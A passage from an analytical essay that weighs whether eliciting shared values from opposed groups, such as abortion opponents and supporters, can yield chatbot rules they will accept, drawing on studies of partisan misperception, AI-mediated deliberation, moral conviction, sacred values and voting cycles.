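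In 1974 Congress created a national commission to recommend rules for medical and psychological research on human beings. Albert Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and Stephen Toulmin worked for it as a consultant. The members included scientists, lawyers and ethicists of several faiths and none. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin report that the commissioners usually agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research but began to disagree when they explained why. In their account, the commissioners' certainty came from a shared sense of what was at stake in each kind of case.

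This comes from two participants who were defending a method of reasoning from cases, so it deserves some caution. The commissioners had years to talk, a common set of facts and a duty to produce recommendations, unlike people who get 15 minutes with a chatbot. They also eventually agreed on the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which underlie their best-known document, the Belmont Report. Their agreement on cases was weakest where it would matter most for the girl. In the commission's first report, on research involving fetuses, the law professor David Louisell dissented from recommendations that would permit some research on fetuses about to be aborted or unable to survive. He wrote that the recommendations sacrificed innocent human life to a supposed social need.

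Sunstein's view and the Meaning Alignment Institute's imply different results for the trial's 500 participants. If the institute is right, supporters and opponents of abortion should endorse the same cards more readily than the same replies. If Sunstein's pattern holds, both groups should approve some of the same replies for reasons they would not share. For example, the pastor might approve of a reply that asks the girl what frightens her most because it slows her down, while the volunteer might approve because it treats her as the one who decides.

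The institute does see the appeal of cases, and it collected values for particular messages because law relies on precedent as well as constitutions. Klingefjord and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang to supplement an AI's principles with decisions about specific cases, as in case law. They object that it requires somebody to choose the experts in advance. Case decisions also have to cover new situations. A court can decide the dispute in front of it without settling the next one, but a model trained on a thousand approved replies will extend them to millions of new messages. Somebody who approved the reply to the Christian girl hasn't said whether a married woman of 40, or a girl pregnant after a rape, should get a similar one. To decide which cases are alike, people must decide what mattered in the first, and the commissioners disagreed about that kind of question.

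### What people choose when they see the replies

Americans of both parties seem to perceive some of the same political slant in AI replies. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed replies from 24 models on 30 political questions to about 10,000 Americans and collected more than 180,000 judgments of which way the replies leaned. Respondents, including many Democrats, judged nearly all the models to lean left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 questions. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the replies expressed more ambivalence and respondents rated them as more neutral. Republicans then became modestly more interested in using the models.

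That is real agreement about cases, and nobody had to define neutrality first. It could give the government or a company a workable test, in which a reply counts as neutral when both parties see little slant in it. But people can agree that a reply leans one way without agreeing that it should be neutral. A Democrat can notice that an answer on abortion leans left and think it should lean left. Ratings of slant also can't distinguish a balanced reply from an evasive one, and raters might see slant in a reply that corrects one party's factual mistake.

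For *Collective Alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to contested messages, then compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied. The two mostly matched, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested. This gives some support to the idea that people can agree on replies. However, a model had to work out which replies the Spec favored, so a participant who ranked them differently might have rejected the principle or only the model's reading of it. The panel also wasn't a sample of committed opponents on abortion, so its members could mostly agree while the people who care most about the issue remained deadlocked.

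CoVal, another OpenAI dataset, collects both kinds of judgment. Participants ranked several replies to each message, and proposed and rated criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid. Such data could show whether people who prefer opposite replies propose the same criteria, or whether people who prefer the same reply do so for opposite reasons. OpenAI warns that the resulting scoring guides depend on the messages, the participants and how the answers are combined. A company that starts from cases therefore still makes choices about values, because it has to choose the cases.

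*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent collection of verdicts with reasons. It covers 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 51,776 verdicts from other users, each with an explanation. The researchers used a language model to extract the values mentioned in the explanations, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. If opponents share values, people who condemned someone should often have mentioned the same values as people who defended that person.

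The published analysis compares people with language models and doesn't report this comparison, but the paper's opening example shows how it could come out. A man can afford to pay for his brother's graduate school but has two children and would rather not. One commenter defends him because he has a greater obligation to his children. Another condemns him because family comes first, and a third because helping would make him a role model for his children. All three could endorse a card about putting family first, but the card wouldn't settle whether he should pay.

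The totals suggest that people's reasons are usually more scattered than this. The ten values that people mentioned most make up only 35.2% of their mentions, and the most common, autonomy, makes up 5.5%. From these figures, two of their mentions picked at random would name the same value only 2% to 3% of the time. The same calculation gives about 10% for the language models, because autonomy alone makes up 22.3% of their mentions. Comments on the same dilemma presumably overlap more than comments picked at random. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divided the values. They counted care, compassion and well-being separately, and a list of six broad values would have shown much more agreement among the same people.

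Russo and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the step from value to verdict, using models in place of people. By default, the models tended to give one dominant verdict on dilemmas that divided people. The researchers then gave a model a few values before each judgment, without telling it the verdict. They drew these values at random, in proportion to how often people mentioned them on that topic. The average gap between the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a mixed group of models and the human share fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas it fell from 31 points to 5.

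This suggests that the values someone has in mind do affect the verdict, which gives some hope that finding common values could change verdicts. However, the figure for the most divisive dilemmas is weaker evidence than it looks. Where people split between 50–50 and 60–40, a model that approved exactly half the time would also miss by about 5 points on average, without considering any values. The 8-point average across all the dilemmas is harder to explain this way, because such a model would do badly wherever people mostly agreed. When the researchers drew broad values from moral foundations theory instead, the models came no closer to people's verdicts. Values such as care and fairness seem too general to settle a particular question like what someone owes his brother.

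A chatbot usually gives one reply, so the researchers also combined several sets of values into a single explanation that reflected a range of reasonable views. They showed 100 people this version and an ordinary one for each of five dilemmas. People recognized the combined version as more pluralistic but preferred it only 51.6% of the time. The dilemmas were everyday quarrels, and the participants weren't chosen for holding opposed positions. The pastor and the volunteer might value a reply that represents both of them more than the participants valued one about other people's quarrels, or each might resent the part that represents the other side.

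## Whether finding shared values lowers hostility and wins acceptance

The pastor and the volunteer might keep ranking the chatbot's replies in opposite orders and still come to dislike each other less, or accept a rule that neither would have written. In the 2023 trial, three-quarters of participants said they had gained respect for the others, which is only a hint that hostility fell. Nobody in the trial had to live under a rule, so it did not test acceptance.

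### How far apart people think they are

Partisans could come to think better of each other, because they exaggerate how much their morals differ. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), visitors to a research website answered the moral foundations questionnaire as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. On average, participants imagined a gap of 1.41 points between the two sides on a six-point scale, while the real gap was 0.57. Even the most extreme liberals and conservatives in the sample differed by only 0.98.

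The two sides make different mistakes. The table covers the half of the questionnaire about which concerns are relevant to right and wrong.

| Foundation | Side that scores higher | Real gap | Gap liberals imagined | Gap conservatives imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberals | 0.57 | 1.78 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | Liberals | 0.67 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| Loyalty | Conservatives | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
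| Authority | Conservatives | 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Purity | Conservatives | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.53 |

Conservatives estimated the gap between the two sides on care almost exactly, while liberals thought it was three times its real size, largely because they greatly underestimated how much conservatives care about harm. Both sides thought the gaps on authority and purity were at least twice their real size. The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and Graham and colleagues warn that its conservatives may know more liberals than most conservatives do, which would make them unusually good at guessing.

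Chambers and Melnyk had earlier studied groups such as supporters and opponents of abortion. Each group thought its adversaries wanted to attack its values, when the adversaries were promoting different ones. The pastor would then see the volunteer as attacking the value of life, when she sees herself as helping the girl. A values card showing him what she attends to could correct that mistake without changing his view of abortion.

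People also misjudge each other's views on matters where almost everyone agrees. In a 2024 paper, *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues asked Americans what share of each party approves of acts such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. People guessed about 23% for the other party and 13% for their own. The real figure was under 5% in both parties, according to *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers. So roughly half of the error about opponents seems to come from a general tendency to overestimate rare things, and the rest seems specific to the other party. Offering a 50-cent bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

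Correcting these errors would remove only part of the hostility. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that both sides rate their opponents as unintelligent more than immoral, so the pastor could learn that the volunteer means well and still think she is a fool. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (2026) argues that the sides differ somewhat in what they count as wrong and therefore blame each other for different offenses. Abortion is the hardest case. Puryear and colleagues mention conservatives who call liberals "baby murderers" as an example of people denying their opponents' basic morality. But the pastor may already know that the volunteer condemns murder. He objects that she doesn't count the fetus among those it is wrong to kill, and he is right about her view.

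### What correction and conversation achieve

Simply learning that a political opponent condemns obvious wrongs can reduce hostility toward him. In one experiment, Puryear and colleagues told 810 people that they would solve puzzles with a partner. Some learned only that the partner was a political opponent, and others also read that he condemned six obvious wrongs. The extra information reduced the share who asked for a different partner from 16.7% to 9.8%. It also reduced dehumanizing descriptions of him, such as that he lacked self-restraint "like an animal", to the level for a political ally. In another experiment, learning that an opponent condemned the six wrongs improved people's view of him more than learning that he shared their hobbies. Learning this could also improve their view of his whole party.

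Everyone would condemn those acts, so the agreement would be as useless a rule for a chatbot as "the AI should always do the right thing". But it made people friendlier. A method could therefore lower hostility by finding values that everyone shares and still give a developer no guidance on what the chatbot should tell the girl.

Conversation has a similar effect if people avoid the subjects that divide them. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes on what a perfect day would look like. Half of the pairs knew they were talking to someone from the other party, and half did not. Those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters, on a 100-degree scale, than those who did not. Santoro and Broockman say a change of that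 size would reverse about two decades of growing dislike, but the effect had vanished three months later.

Their second experiment, with 338 people, repeated the perfect-day calls and had other pairs discuss either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the other one. The perfect-day calls again increased warmth, but neither political topic did so significantly. People who had talked about their own party's strengths also felt less listened to than the comparison group did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an open exchange about beliefs will reconcile the pastor and the volunteer, although a conversation about party loyalty is a crude substitute for a careful interview about values.

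People became warmer because they knew that the pleasant stranger belonged to the other party. For values elicitation, this implies that a values card can reduce hostility only if its readers know that opponents wrote or endorsed it.

Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu led a much larger comparison with 32,059 Americans, published in 2024 as *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. The team chose 25 short online treatments from 252 ideas submitted by researchers and activists, and tested them against the same control group. Of these, 23 reduced animosity toward the other party, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale on which the control group averaged 68. The most effective treatments showed people likable individuals with different politics or stressed an identity that both parties share. One called "Moral similarities and differences" ranked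 around the middle. Stressing shared morals seems to help, but no more than stressing a common nationality or telling a sympathetic story.

It is less clear how long such effects last. Grossmann's podcast page *How to reduce partisan animosity* (2023) says the effects of the 25 treatments lasted but gives no figures. Voelkel and colleagues say they weren't looking for treatments with large and lasting effects after a single viewing. Puryear and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of their correction lasted, and they cite other work in which the effects of correcting political misperceptions faded.

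### Whether warmer feelings change anything else

Warmer feelings did not reliably bring people's policy views closer to the other party's in either of Santoro and Broockman's experiments. The first experiment also found no increase in support for cooperation between the parties in Congress. The larger study is a little more encouraging, because treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce opposition to bipartisan cooperation. But none of its eight outcomes measured people's positions on issues such as abortion, and only six of the treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices.

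Liking opponents more may not even lead people to treat them fairly. In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026), Americans played games for real money around the 2024 election. In one, a player could keep $2.50 or pass it to a partner. If he passed it on, the partner kept $2.50 whatever she did, and decided whether he got $3.75 or nothing. Only 8.1% of partners left a supporter of their own party with nothing, but 34% did so to an opponent, and those who did generally felt they should.

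The researchers then tried an established treatment for partisan dislike, which made opponents more likable but did not reduce the discrimination. This matters for the fifth premise because accepting a rule for the chatbot is more like passing on the money than feeling warm toward an opponent. The pastor could come to like the volunteer and still think it his duty to fight any rule under which the chatbot sends a girl to her clinic.

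### A machine that writes the common statement

Google DeepMind tested acceptance more directly with a system called the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Members of small groups, usually of five, each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election chose the winner. Members then criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

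The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the system's statements higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system beats professionals. Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 percentage points on average. On a question that splits people evenly, that would be like four people in every hundred changing sides, leaving a split of 54 to 46.

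A system that picks whichever draft the group will like best could easily favor bland ones, but some evidence counts against this. The informativeness ratings suggest that readers found substance in the statements, and an analysis of the texts showed that successful ones incorporated the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. In an earlier paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement. Those members were more likely to reject it, which would not happen if every statement were bland enough to suit anybody.

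So the statements were about the particular people who wrote the opinions, unlike Forer's horoscope. But a statement can mention everyone's concerns without ranking them. Participants judged the text without applying it to new cases, so two of them could have endorsed the same sentence about protecting the vulnerable with different people in mind. The participants were also ordinary volunteers rather than campaigners.

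Some of the same researchers suggest in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2025) that such a system could let far more people take part while treating them equally, but they say that key challenges remain. One obvious challenge for a chatbot's rule is that five people in a room are satisfied with a statement they helped shape, whereas a company needs one that millions of people who never took part will accept.

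### Why strong convictions resist a deal

The people most likely to reject a company's rule are those who see the issue as a matter of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls this moral conviction and distinguishes it from holding a strong opinion. A person can care intensely about a football club or a tax rate without thinking that everyone else is morally obliged to agree. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people with more moral conviction about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed, even if those people were only shopkeepers. Groups divided over such an issue showed less goodwill and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for how strong, important and certain people's attitudes were. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, also links such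 convictions to dogmatism and intolerance, but notes that they inspire activism and social progress too.

A fair process may be a poor substitute for agreement. Skitka and Mullen (2002) followed public opinion on Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought to keep him in the United States when his father wanted him home. Federal agents seized the boy and returned him to his father. People with strong moral convictions judged the fairness of the process mostly by whether it produced the outcome they considered right, and much less by what they had thought of the procedure beforehand. If a company consulted the public carefully about abortion, the losing side would probably still find fault with the consultation.

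Offering money would probably make matters worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal asked people to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. In some versions they also received a material benefit, and in others the adversary also gave up something sacred. Among people who considered the issue sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, and the adversary's symbolic sacrifice reduced it.

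Their finding adds to Fiske and Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs. The settlers and refugees would not sell what they held sacred, but they became less hostile to a deal when the other side also suffered a loss that money couldn't measure. The two sides didn't have to share a sacred value for this to happen, as long as each recognized that the other had one.

Talking about values can push people further apart. In *The implications of value conflict*, Kouzakova, Harinck and colleagues (2012) presented the same disagreements to some people as conflicts of interest and to others as conflicts of value. The second group felt more personally involved and saw less common ground with the other side. Neighbors who disagree over the cost of a fence can split the bill, but if the fence comes to stand for respect, each may feel that giving way would make them a lesser person.

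This runs counter to the hope behind *Getting to Yes*. Looking beneath positions may work when it uncovers a worry about troops, but backfire when it uncovers a commitment that defines the person. Supporters of values elicitation can reply that participants in those experiments never learned that their opponents held values they recognized, which the trial's cards were supposed to show. That is fair, but the cards would have to do more than correct the exaggerated views that opponents already have of each other.

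### When there is no balancing value

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that some questions are "fundamentally about win-lose power dynamics" and have no third value that both sides would find wiser. They expect these questions to appear as cycles in the moral graph, and say that their process cannot resolve them. Their trial produced one small cycle, and they ignored the arrows in it. For such questions, they suggest either separate personalized models or another method of choosing, such as a vote.

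Separate models would help most with disputes in which people mainly care about the replies they get themselves. A devout user could have a chatbot that quotes scripture without bothering an atheist who has one that doesn't. On abortion, each side also cares what the chatbot tells everyone else, so the two sides would instead fight over which version is the default, whether parents can choose for their children, and what limits apply to every version. They would care most about the default, since it would reach the most people. Separate versions might also deepen hostility, because a company would have little reason to make a chatbot for liberals tell them that the gap between the two sides on care is only a third of what they think.

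A vote would at least produce an answer, though it can run into a cycle of its own. Suppose voters choose whether the AI should offer the girl a clinic, offer her a pregnancy center, or refuse to answer.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Clinic | Center | Refusal |
| 35% | Center | Refusal | Clinic |
| 25% | Refusal | Clinic | Center |

The first group thinks any help is better than none, the second wants to keep her away from the clinic, and the third wants the chatbot to stay out of it but prefers a medical answer if it must speak. In these invented figures, the clinic beats the center by 65% to 35%, the center beats refusal by 75% to 25%, and refusal beats the clinic by 60% to 40%, so each option loses to another. If the company held two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, it could get any result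 by choosing which two options to put to the first vote. Some voting rules break this loop by ignoring the narrowest defeat. The clinic would then win, even though 60% of voters prefer refusal to the clinic.

Choosing one reply by simple majority would avoid this problem, but not the one that Skitka and Mullen describe. The losing side would still have to accept a process that it believed had got a question of life or freedom wrong. The company would also have to decide who could vote on a product with users in many countries. But voting has an advantage over a values card because the losers don't have to pretend they agreed. They can accept that they lost and, if there will be another vote, campaign to win it, as they do after elections.

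The work on sacred values suggests an exchange of concessions, which the trial paper doesn't discuss. Supporters of abortion rights might accept a reply that acknowledges, without a disclaimer, that many people believe an abortion ends a child's life. Opponents might accept a reply that says plainly that the decision is the girl's. Each side would be making a painful concession and could see the other doing the same. The company couldn't make these concessions on their behalf, because neither side would count a sentence from a software firm as a sacrifice by its opponents. Churches, clinics and campaign groups would have to offer them publicly, but the people with the standing to do that often have the members who would be angriest if they did.
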